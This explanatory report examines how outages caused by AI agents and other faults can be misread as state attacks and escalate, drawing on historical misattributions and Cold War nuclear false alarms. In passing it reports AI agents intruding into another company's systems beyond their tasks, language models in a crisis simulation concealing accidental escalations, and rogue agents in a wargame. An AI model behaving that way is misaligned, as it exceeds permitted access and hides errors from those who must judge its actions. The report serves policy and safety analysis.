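# When Civilian Digital Failures Are Mistaken for Attacks: AI Agent Outages, Attribution and Escalation

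## What turns an outage into a security crisis?

An outage is a loss or serious degradation of a digital service, whatever its cause. The cause is usually ordinary, such as a faulty update, a wrong setting, or more traffic than the servers can carry. Governments still have reason to watch outages, because hostile states and criminals also disable digital services, and because banks, ports and armed forces depend on many of the same networks and suppliers. Users can see only that a service isn't working. Engineers have to find out why, sometimes with help from intelligence agencies, and this can take days or weeks.

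A security crisis begins when a government treats an outage as a possible attack and starts to weigh a response. Sometimes it is right to do so. A false alarm occurs when officials mistake an outage for an attack although nobody intended harm. A missed attack is the opposite error, in which officials mistake an attack for an event that nobody intended to be harmful. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely. Officials who treat every large outage as hostile will miss few attacks but raise many false alarms, while officials who wait for proof will raise few false alarms but miss many attacks.

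AI agents are a new source of outages. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe the usual loop, in which a language model drafts a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a database query, uses it, checks the result and repeats the process, sometimes for dozens of actions without human input.

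Agents that work in the same networks can also fail together. Their interactions can produce emergent failures, which nobody built or told any of them to cause. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give two reasons to expect such failures. Few companies can afford to train the best models, so many agents are likely to run on a small number of similar models and share their weaknesses. Systems that adapt to one another can also form feedback loops. A system that works as intended when its developer tests it alone may therefore still contribute to serious harm across the network. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, small experiments and comparisons with power grids and financial markets, so it shows that such failures are plausible but not how often they will occur. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws a stronger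 conclusion from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack for correcting errors. Small faults can spread this way without AI. According to WUWM's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), a technician forced through a router installation in Arkansas and set off the flood of signals that halted US air traffic that month.

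### An invented example

The following case is fictional, and later sections return to it. Warships from countries A and B face each other in a disputed strait. At 14:00 a commercial status feed, a service that reports which data centres are working, wrongly lists one of A's large cloud regions as failing. AI agents from three vendors read the feed. One vendor's agents route card payments, another's manage cloud computing, and the third's book freight. All of them move their work to the next region, as their owners would want.

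That region normally serves 60,000 requests a minute and can serve 100,000. The move brings another 60,000. Queues form, and answers come back so late that the agents count nearly every request as failed. The three vendors happen to use the same default, so each agent resends a failed request up to three times at fixed intervals. With up to four attempts each, 120,000 requests a minute can become 480,000, arriving in waves. By 14:50 shops in A cannot take cards, offices cannot open their files and ports cannot release containers.

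The overload continues after the error that caused it is fixed. An employee corrects the feed at 14:30, and the region's own load falls back to 60,000 requests a minute. But nearly all of these requests are still failing, and resending them brings the total to 240,000 a minute, far more than the region can serve. An engineer who checks the feed at 15:00 finds no error in it.

Matters are worse because one vendor rents servers in B, so part of the traffic comes from B's territory, and because the freight service also books the civilian tankers that refuel A's fleet. This is an emergent failure, in which nobody meant harm and no agent broke into anything. But an official in A's capital knows only that payments, cloud computing and freight failed within an hour during a stand-off, under waves of traffic that came partly from the rival's territory.

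### Four causes that look alike from outside

The official has four possibilities to consider. The outage may be an accident, which covers human mistakes, broken equipment and emergent failures like the one in the example. It may be a crime. In 2021 the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, shut it down after a ransomware attack. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) excludes the case from its set of state-run attacks because the attacker was a criminal affiliate, not a state organ. The outage may also be a state operation, such as the AcidRain malware that disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network in 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. Or autonomous agents may have caused it without anyone's orders.

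Accidents and unordered agent attacks are easy to confuse because no person intended the damage in either case. In an unordered attack, however, agents break into or disable systems that nobody told them to touch, and they leave real traces of intrusion. An investigator who correctly finds a break-in can therefore wrongly conclude that somebody ordered it. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, went to the FBI after an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing who or what was responsible. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents.

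These causes can overlap. A state may pay criminals, and an agent that a state deploys may go well beyond its task. The distinction still matters because different people need to respond to each cause: engineers to an accident, police to a crime, diplomats and perhaps armed forces to a state operation, and whoever can shut the agents down if nobody is directing them.

### Five steps from failure to force

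An outage can become a military confrontation in five steps.

1. A failure occurs.
2. Someone suspects an attack.
3. A government names a culprit.
4. Its leaders choose a response.
5. The other side reads that response and acts on its reading.

Nobody has documented this whole sequence, from the failure of an AI agent to the use of military force. The evidence covers only parts of it and comes from ordinary outages that raised suspicion, false alarms in nuclear warning systems, disputed attributions, and exercises in which officials faced an invented crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that one large outage in ten raises serious suspicion, one such suspicion in ten leads a government to blame a state, and one such accusation in ten brings a military response. The chance of all three is then one in a thousand. In a naval stand-off, each probability might rise to one in two, making the chance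 of all three one in eight. Rates from calm years are therefore a poor guide to the risk during a crisis, because the same tension makes several steps more likely at once.

The chain is easiest to stop at the outage itself. In the example, if agents had waited for random intervals before resending, the waves of requests would have broken up, but total demand would still have exceeded capacity. A limit on resending would have reduced the excess, but even one repeat per request would have been too many. After the feed was corrected, 60,000 requests and 60,000 repeats would still have exceeded the 100,000 that the region could serve. The agents needed a rule that made them stop sending for several minutes, or a second source to check before they moved their work. Any competent vendor could add such rules, but it is less clear whether vendors would see the need, since Hammond and colleagues observe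 that developers test today's systems in isolation.

Next, people begin to suspect an attack, and coincidental outages add to the suspicion. During a run of US outages in November 2026, the Director of National Intelligence denied any cyberattack, while Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that a common agent behind the failures seemed very unlikely but that he could not rule it out. Both statements were reasonable. A well-supported ordinary explanation reduces doubt, and companies hold most of the material for one. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's agent incidents, finds that the responsible organisations coordinated badly. It calls for a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence and set terms for independent access to it. These proposals are sensible but would not be enough in the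 example, because each of the three vendors would see somebody else's service failing without knowing that its own agents were helping to cause it. A duty to report that begins only when a company knows its part would produce no reports during the first hour.

Attribution is the judgement of who or what caused an incident, and on whose orders. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides it into three levels: which state's system acted, who deployed that system, and who commanded the deployment. A finding at one level does not settle another. If an official in A traces traffic to servers in B and concludes that B's government ordered an attack, the official has inferred a command from the location of a machine. The same paper notes that, according to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, even an operation's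 origin in government machines is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to the state.

AI agents make it harder to trace activity from a machine to the person responsible. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. Conflict makes tracing harder still, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that monitors may lack reliable information about uncontrolled AI systems inside a conflict zone. Routinely reporting confidence separately for each level of attribution, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer, can help slow escalation at this step. A government under public pressure during a stand-off may find that answer hard to give.

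Leaders then choose a response, which depends heavily on whom they have been told to blame. The best evidence for this comes from RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which describes one scenario run four times with different players acting as senior US national security officials. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had disrupted water, power and autonomous vehicles and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could say who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it. Players who considered China the attacker spoke of an act of war and of moving first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If the attackers were terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw these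 options as mutually exclusive, so wrongly blaming China would have led them to confront the government whose help they needed.

The exercise is limited as evidence. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts filled the rest. The scenario also opened with an attack, so no player had to ask whether one had occurred, which is the first thing A's leaders would need to know. Still, players in every run looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These measures would give leaders more time. But players also feared a second strike, and uncertainty about further attacks inclined them towards more aggressive and preventive action.

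The danger from here is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, in this case from a digital incident towards military force. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) distinguishes accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation. Broadly, accidental escalation starts with a malfunction or an unauthorised act. Inadvertent escalation happens when a government takes a deliberate step but does not intend the reaction it provokes. Catalytic escalation happens when a third party turns two rivals on each other, hoping to benefit. All three could occur in the example because the outage is a malfunction, A's response may provoke B more than A intends, and a third country, C, could plant evidence against B.

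B now has to interpret A's response, and even defensive steps are ambiguous during a stand-off. If A's fleet switches to protected communications while its government cuts data links, A could be sheltering from an attack or preparing one. B also knows that it did not attack A, so A's accusation looks to B like a pretext. B will deny it, but A will learn little from the denial because a guilty B would deny it too.

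*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers some evidence of such misreadings from simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders. The simulation included accidents that made a move harsher than the model had intended, and at least one occurred in 18 of 21 games. The models did not reveal these accidents, though the prompts gave them the chance, and their opponents tended to read escalation as deliberate. Language models are not heads of government, and the game's design may partly explain the result. But the study links it to a bias that scholars have described in real crises, the tendency to explain a rival's conduct by its character and overlook its circumstances.

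An explanation that B can check, sent over a channel both governments already use, can slow or stop escalation at this last step. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that states must agree on ways to communicate before they deploy autonomous weapons, partly because AI failures are hard to explain simply. The paper's argument concerns military systems, but failures of commercial systems are just as hard to explain. At 15:00, A can truthfully tell B only which defensive measures it is taking, that its ships have no new orders, and that it does not yet know what caused the outage.

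## Which ordinary failures have been taken for attacks?

Officials have been in A's position before, having to explain a fault or a break-in when they already had a rival in mind. Four cases are documented well enough to trace from the first alarm to the correction. None involved AI agents, and only one closely resembles the outage in the example. In Illinois in 2011, a water pump broke down and officials reported a Russian hack. In Vermont in 2016, the alarm came from one laptop, and nothing had broken down. In 1998, intruders did break into US military computers, but officials suspected the wrong people. In Syria in 2018, a military warning system gave a false alarm, and air defence crews fired missiles.

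### Solar Sunrise, February 1998

In early 1998 the United States was preparing to strike Iraq, which had refused UN weapons inspectors access to three sites. About 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier were heading for the Persian Gulf. That February, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified military computer systems, in what investigators named Solar Sunrise (National Security Archive, 2023). The trail led back through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq.

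Iraq was a reasonable suspect because the intruders had reached logistics and administrative systems that the armed forces needed in order to deploy. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to all field offices dated 18 February, noted that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised "major concerns" at the Department of Defense. But anyone who tries one known exploit on every unpatched machine will look systematic. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the intruders used a weakness that military administrators had received orders to patch the previous December, and many had not done so.

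On 25 February 1998, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told reporters that it was too early to tell whether the intrusions were hackers playing, but that the Pentagon saw no evidence of a tie to Iraq (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 1998). In March, after investigators had found the culprits, he said the suspicion had faded. After about a week, officials had thought the intruders were "probably hackers", though the overseas link kept them from being sure (Kozaryn, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, 1998). Hindsight may have made that early judgement sound firmer than it was.

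Investigators took about three weeks to find the culprits. They sought nine court orders and traced the intrusions through servers in several countries, while steering the intruders towards sites that were already compromised and giving them worthless files to download. The search led to a house in Cloverdale, California. Two 16-year-olds had carried out the intrusions under the guidance of an older teenager in Israel. During the search, the Pentagon moved to 24-hour shifts and set up a crisis action team. The measures Hamre described were all defensive.

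Of the four, Solar Sunrise is the most similar to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Both were real intrusions, and in both the hard part was finding out who, if anyone, had ordered them.

### The Illinois water pump, November 2011

In June 2011 the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, Illinois, asked a contractor, Jim Mimlitz, to check some data, and he logged in from Russia, where he was on a family holiday. Five months later a pump failed. On 8 November a repairman found a Russian internet address beside Mimlitz's username in the logs of the district's control system. Fox News, drawing on Wired, reported that the finding went to the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution and then to the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, which pools information from many agencies.

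On 10 November the centre issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", which alleged that an intruder at a Russian address had switched the control system on and off until the pump burnt out. Investigators had assumed that someone had stolen Mimlitz's password. Nobody had phoned him, and he told the Associated Press (2011) that he could have cleared the matter up quickly.

The United States was in no particular crisis with Russia that month, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs US pours water on the idea* describes a sharp rise in concern about attacks on industrial controls since the discovery of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The report about the pump leaked, and by 18 November the security blog Krebs on Security (2011) had written that a cyberattack might have destroyed the pump and appeared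 to be part of a larger intrusion at a US software provider. A Department of Homeland Security official was already playing the story down.

The department's specialists in industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, had learned of the report only on 16 November, six days after its release. They asked for the evidence, received a log file and found no evidence of an intrusion in it. They then sent a team to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more logs. On 23 November, ICS-CERT announced in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) that it and the FBI had found no intrusion and no malicious traffic from Russia. ICS-CERT (2011) reported in its December newsletter that an independent inspector had since found that the pump failed from physical and mechanical problems that developed over time. The district's customers never lost service.

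### Burlington Electric, December 2016

On 29 December 2016, amid a dispute over Russian interference in the US election, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a report on a Russian hacking campaign they called Grizzly Steppe. Federal officials also shared suspect code and internet addresses with executives in 16 sectors, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Utility Cyber Attack that Wasn’t, for Now* (2017).

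Burlington Electric, a city-owned utility in Vermont, began scanning for them the next morning. Its general manager told WNPR, a public radio station, that the scan flagged suspicious traffic when an employee went to Yahoo to check email. The utility took the employee's computer off its business network and alerted the authorities.

That evening the Washington Post, citing US officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The utility said late that night that the laptop was not connected to its grid systems, as Seven Days' *Burlington Electric Discovers Russia-Linked Malware on Laptop* (2016) reported. The Post corrected its claim about the grid a day after publication. Two days later, according to Seven Days' *Morning Read* (2017), a follow-up story in the Post cast doubt even on the link between the laptop and the Russian campaign.

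Fortune (2017) reported that many critics found the government's report too broad, which would help explain the false match. If a thousand organisations scan for the same list and one in a hundred has innocent traffic that matches it, ten will raise an alarm even if nobody has attacked any of them.

At the time, MuckRock's *The other Russian cyberattack that never happened* compared this case with the one in Illinois and noted that a Senate report had severely criticised Homeland Security over the earlier Illinois case.

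### Syrian air defences, April 2018

On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites in Syria that they linked to chemical weapons. A week earlier an air strike had hit a Syrian air base, and Damascus had blamed Israel. Late on 16 April, according to Radio Farda, Syrian state television reported that air defences had shot down missiles aimed at the Shayrat airfield. The broadcast called this an "aggression" but named no attacker. A media unit of the Lebanese group Hezbollah said missiles had also targeted a base near Damascus.

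Hours later the Syrian military withdrew the claim. A military source told the state news agency that a false alarm about a breach of Syrian airspace had set off the sirens and led to the firing of several missiles (DW, *Syrian media retracts claim of missile attack*, 2018). By then the Pentagon had denied any US military activity in the area. Israel's military declined to comment.

Even after the correction, an unnamed commander in the alliance backing the Syrian government blamed the malfunction on a joint Israeli and US electronic attack on Syrian radar, according to *Syria says false alarm set off its air defences*, a Reuters report in Gulf Times. If he was right, there was a real attack, but of a different kind. He offered no public evidence, and the military source did not say what had caused the alarm, so this is the least certain of the four cases.

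| Case | Tension at the time | First reading, and who held it | How long it lasted | What corrected it | Action in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | US preparations to strike Iraq | Possible Iraqi attack; a suspicion among US defence and FBI officials | About three weeks, weakening after the first | A trace to teenagers in California | Round-the-clock monitoring; a crisis team |
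| Illinois pump, 2011 | General fear of attacks on control systems | A hack from Russia; a state intelligence centre, then some of the press | 13 days from report to official finding | Log analysis and a site visit | A federal team went to the utility |
| Burlington Electric, 2016 | Dispute over Russian election interference | Russian hackers in the grid; unnamed US officials and the Washington Post | About a day for the grid claim; three for the Russian link | The utility's statement; further reporting | The utility isolated the laptop |
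| Syria, 2018 | Allied missile strikes two days earlier | Incoming missiles; the Syrian military and state television | Hours | A statement from a Syrian military source | Crews fired several missiles |

### What the cases have in common

People in all four cases were already expecting an attack, though in Illinois only in a general way. Tension affects how hard people look as well as how they interpret what they find. Burlington Electric ran its scan because the government had issued a warning the day before. In a quieter week the laptop would probably have gone unnoticed.

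In each of the three digital cases, the suspicion of an attack also depended on one clue: a gateway to Iraq, a Russian address or a match with a published list. The first two clues were accurate, but like the traffic from B's servers in the invented example, they showed only where a connection had passed. The Illinois log also contained evidence against a hack, because the username belonged to the district's contractor and the login came five months before the pump broke.

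In Illinois and Vermont, the accusation became public before anyone had properly questioned the people who ran the system. The evidence for this is firmer for Illinois. For Vermont, RealKM, a knowledge management website, inferred that the Post had published before it had any quotes from the utility. In Solar Sunrise, a technical publication had already printed a fairly detailed account when reporters asked Hamre directly about Iraq, but he did not accuse Iraq. The Pentagon therefore had no accusation to withdraw when investigators traced the intrusions to California.

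One phone call could have settled the Illinois case, because the man who had logged in remembered doing it. Asking the operator first is still a good rule, but it would help less in the invented example, where no vendor knows what part it played in the outage.

The misreading that was corrected fastest was the only one that led anyone to fire. Syrian crews who believed that missiles were on their way had minutes to decide whether to fire, so a correction that took hours came too late. In the other three cases no leader had to act against a foreign state that day, which may be why slower corrections did so little harm. The nuclear false alarms of the Cold War also involved an apparent attack and only minutes to judge it.

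### Misreadings that stay private

These four cases are a poor sample, because companies and intelligence agencies have little reason to announce that they wrongly suspected a foreign state. In its bulletin on the pump, ICS-CERT called it "highly unusual" to name the affected organisation and explained that it had done so because unconfirmed information had already leaked. Without the leak, the team could have reached the same finding and the public would never have heard of it.

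Early publication is common among the known cases partly because misreadings become known through leaks and other publication. The four cases therefore cannot show how often officials suspect an attack, check and quietly drop the idea, which may well be the usual outcome.

Even a famous case can leave a thin official record. The National Security Archive's *SOLAR SUNRISE After 25 Years* reports that a search of official websites found only a couple of dozen items on the intrusions. One was a 99-page attorney general's report that mentioned the intrusions in a single footnote. Misreadings that nobody corrected are even harder to find, because governments would still list them as attacks. Four cases in twenty years are therefore almost no guide to how often such errors happen.

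Three events in 2025 and 2026 prompted talk of an attack: the Iberian blackout of 2025, a routing anomaly in Venezuela and the US outages of November 2026. The evidence that those suspicions were wrong is not yet as well documented as it is for Illinois or Burlington.

Some reports like the one from Illinois concern real attacks, as happened at water utilities in Minnesota in 2026. According to WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026), state officials and others familiar with the incidents had concluded that Iranian state-sponsored hackers were "likely" responsible, although they did not name a group. Both cases involved trouble at Midwestern water utilities, a foreign suspect and a leaked document, but the Minnesota judgement was based on more than a single login. Since April, the federal cybersecurity agency had been warning that Iran-linked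 hackers were targeting the small industrial computers that automate equipment in critical infrastructure. An official who had learned from Illinois to dismiss such reports would probably have missed an attack.

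## How did nuclear warning systems survive their false alarms?

The Syrian crews in 2018 had minutes to judge an alarm, and they fired. American, Soviet and Russian officers have had about as long to judge alarms of nuclear attack, but nobody has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false one. This is partly because of how the officers could check what their screens showed.

### How officers check a missile warning

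*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the American system as it stood that year, when the two US senators investigated a pair of false alarms. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later. Engineers call this dual phenomenology. The two sensors respond to different physical effects, so few faults or natural events would set off both. In 1960, before the satellites existed, a moonrise over Norway caused a radar in Greenland to report dozens of Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

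Confirmation from a second sensor affected how much officers believed a warning, but they could still take protective steps, such as starting bomber engines, on a single unconfirmed report. The order of reports also mattered. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, described a false report in *Daily Report Item* (1978). It came from a radar that should have been among the last to detect a missile, so he thought an attack very unlikely from the start. Officers settled the question in seven minutes.

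Officers never had long to check a warning. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have arrived sooner and destroyed radars and command posts. Warning data went to NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, which passed its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers at the other three could compare NORAD's analysis with the original readings.

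Officers discussed anything doubtful in telephone conferences. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate a detection. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over 18 months:

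| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore considered a possible threat nearly twice a week. One of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real missiles, which Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands in training on 15 March 1980. Odom recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists a fifth such conference on 6 June 1980, but a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that officers handled the alarm without holding one.

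The conference of 3 October 1979 shows how much depended on judgement. At four in the morning, a West Coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have opened a higher call at once with the defence secretary and the national security adviser, and that officers had considered doing so. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom found the episode "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

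### 9 November 1979: a test scenario on live screens

Five weeks later, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to a National Security Archive posting. A simulated attack had entered NORAD's live display, and the system automatically passed it on to the other command posts.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that NORAD's display conflicted with the sensor data. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

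The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that by then NORAD had launched ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the nuclear forces' alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was closer to the event, though he also had reason to reassure the president.

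According to the National Security Archive, the false attack came from software for testing NORAD's computers and reached the live display in a way nobody could explain. The Archive calls the familiar explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. After months of tests, NORAD's commander reported in a letter the Archive has published that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

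The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter on 14 November that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that top US leaders had not known of the warning at the time. The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the Soviet side found that reply unsatisfactory.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980 a faulty chip, worth 46 cents, began to replace some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed normal, and its officers had no way to see what they were sending. The first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. For 3 June, Brown's next report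 to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and the Senate report together give this sequence:

- **2:26 a.m.:** SAC's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and the number soon jumps to 200.
- **Within two minutes:** SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. When the screen clears, the crews shut the engines down but stay aboard.
- **After six minutes:** SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
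- **After twelve minutes:** The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer opens a missile display conference. Soon it shows 220 missiles that have supposedly landed already.
- **After 32 minutes:** The threat assessment conference ends. SAC ends its alert a minute later.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different things. The Pentagon's duty officer then called the threat assessment conference to close the incident by letting everyone know there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered protective steps, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was under way.

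After 3 June, technicians added a program to catch the error, but it failed on 6 June, when NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then switched to backup computers. It later changed the format of the test message and gave its officers a display of what they were sending out. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews on any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to check NORAD's data against the sensors first.

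Sources disagree about which of these alarms was behind a well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200, and was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's 2012 account, which quotes the story from the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, dates it to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June fault would produce numbers containing only twos and zeros, which fits 2,200 but not 250.

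### 26 September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

The US alarms came in relatively calm periods. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in November 1979 to low tension. By 1983 relations were much worse. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), some senior Soviet officials feared that a Western first strike might come under cover of a NATO exercise. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. These could reach the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, while Soviet sensors gave 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack (The National Interest, *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*).

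Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the control centre near Moscow, reported a false alarm. He later said he had thought that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and that he had not fully trusted a system that had only recently entered service. Ground radars, which needed more time to detect anything, never confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had looked like the heat of missile motors.

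Much of the story comes from what Petrov and other former officers said years later, so it is harder to check than the American cases. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But he doubted it partly because it showed only five missiles, and he would not have had that reason if a fault had shown 200, as the American chip did.

### 25 January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

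Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators detected a large rocket whose early flight resembled that of a missile launched from a US submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the warning system. Launch notification agreements between states depend on the receiving government passing the notice to those officers.

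The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable link through which he could authorise a launch. The alarm ended after the rocket's path led away from Russia. Analysts disagree about how close Russian leaders came to a decision. No sensor had failed, but the officers did not know who had launched the rocket or why. A second kind of sensor could only have confirmed that there was a rocket.

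### 13 January 2018: the Hawaii alert

The Hawaii alarm began with a drill, not a sensor reading. The state's emergency agency regularly ran missile drills without warning its staff beforehand, officials at the FCC, the US communications regulator, told its commissioners later that month. That morning, a supervisor ordered one, and the employee at the controls believed the threat was real. The employee had not heard, or had not properly understood, the instructions saying it was a test, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

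At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, telephones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill." Officials received it on their own phones at 8:10 and began to cancel it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018). The Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* records their first public correction, on social media, at 8:20. Officials did not send a correction through the alert system itself until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

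The agency had no part in nuclear command, so its mistake could not trigger the steps SAC's crews took in 1980. But although officials knew almost immediately that the alert was false, they could not promptly tell the people they had frightened.

### Safety or luck?

Two theories give different explanations of why these alarms ended well. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some complex systems are bound to have accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others developed high-reliability theory from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations. It holds that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely if their leaders put safety first, provide backups, train people to act on their own judgement and learn from mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of US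 nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fit it better.

Much of this record supports high-reliability theory. Officers at several posts noticed the errors within minutes, and NORAD learned enough from the November 1979 false alarm not to launch fighters the following June. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had correctly judged what the computers produced. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven argues that talk of a near miss is greatly exaggerated because no missile attack conference had ever met, but the Senate finding behind that claim covers only the years to 1980.

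However, several of the alarms came from measures meant to make the system safer. NORAD's test software and the message that checked its communication lines each put a false attack on the screens. An aircraft took off because of the conference that officers called to end the alarm. Brown assured Carter in November 1979 that the system corrected errors before they spread dangerously, but seven months later he wrote that he considered the situation "very serious". GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". GAO and the two senators could both be right, because GAO was judging the risk of forces reacting too early and the senators were judging the risk of nuclear war.

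Sagan also asks what would have happened under worse conditions, for instance if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests. This was plausible, since Soviet forces launched their four training missiles in March 1980, about ten weeks before the chip first failed. If both had happened on the same night, officers would have seen false numbers while their sensors were detecting real launches. They might still have recognised the error, but it would have been harder.

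Surviving the false alarms is weak evidence that the risk of war was low. If each of the 147 conferences on a possible threat had carried a 2 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through all of them would still have been about one in twenty. Even odds of war at each of the four threat assessment conferences would have left about one chance in sixteen of surviving. Nobody thinks the danger was that high, because officers had working sensors to consult and a launch would have required several more decisions. Where those conditions hold, the record is good evidence that people catch gross technical errors. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so in a crisis, because the best-documented alarms came when few people expected war.

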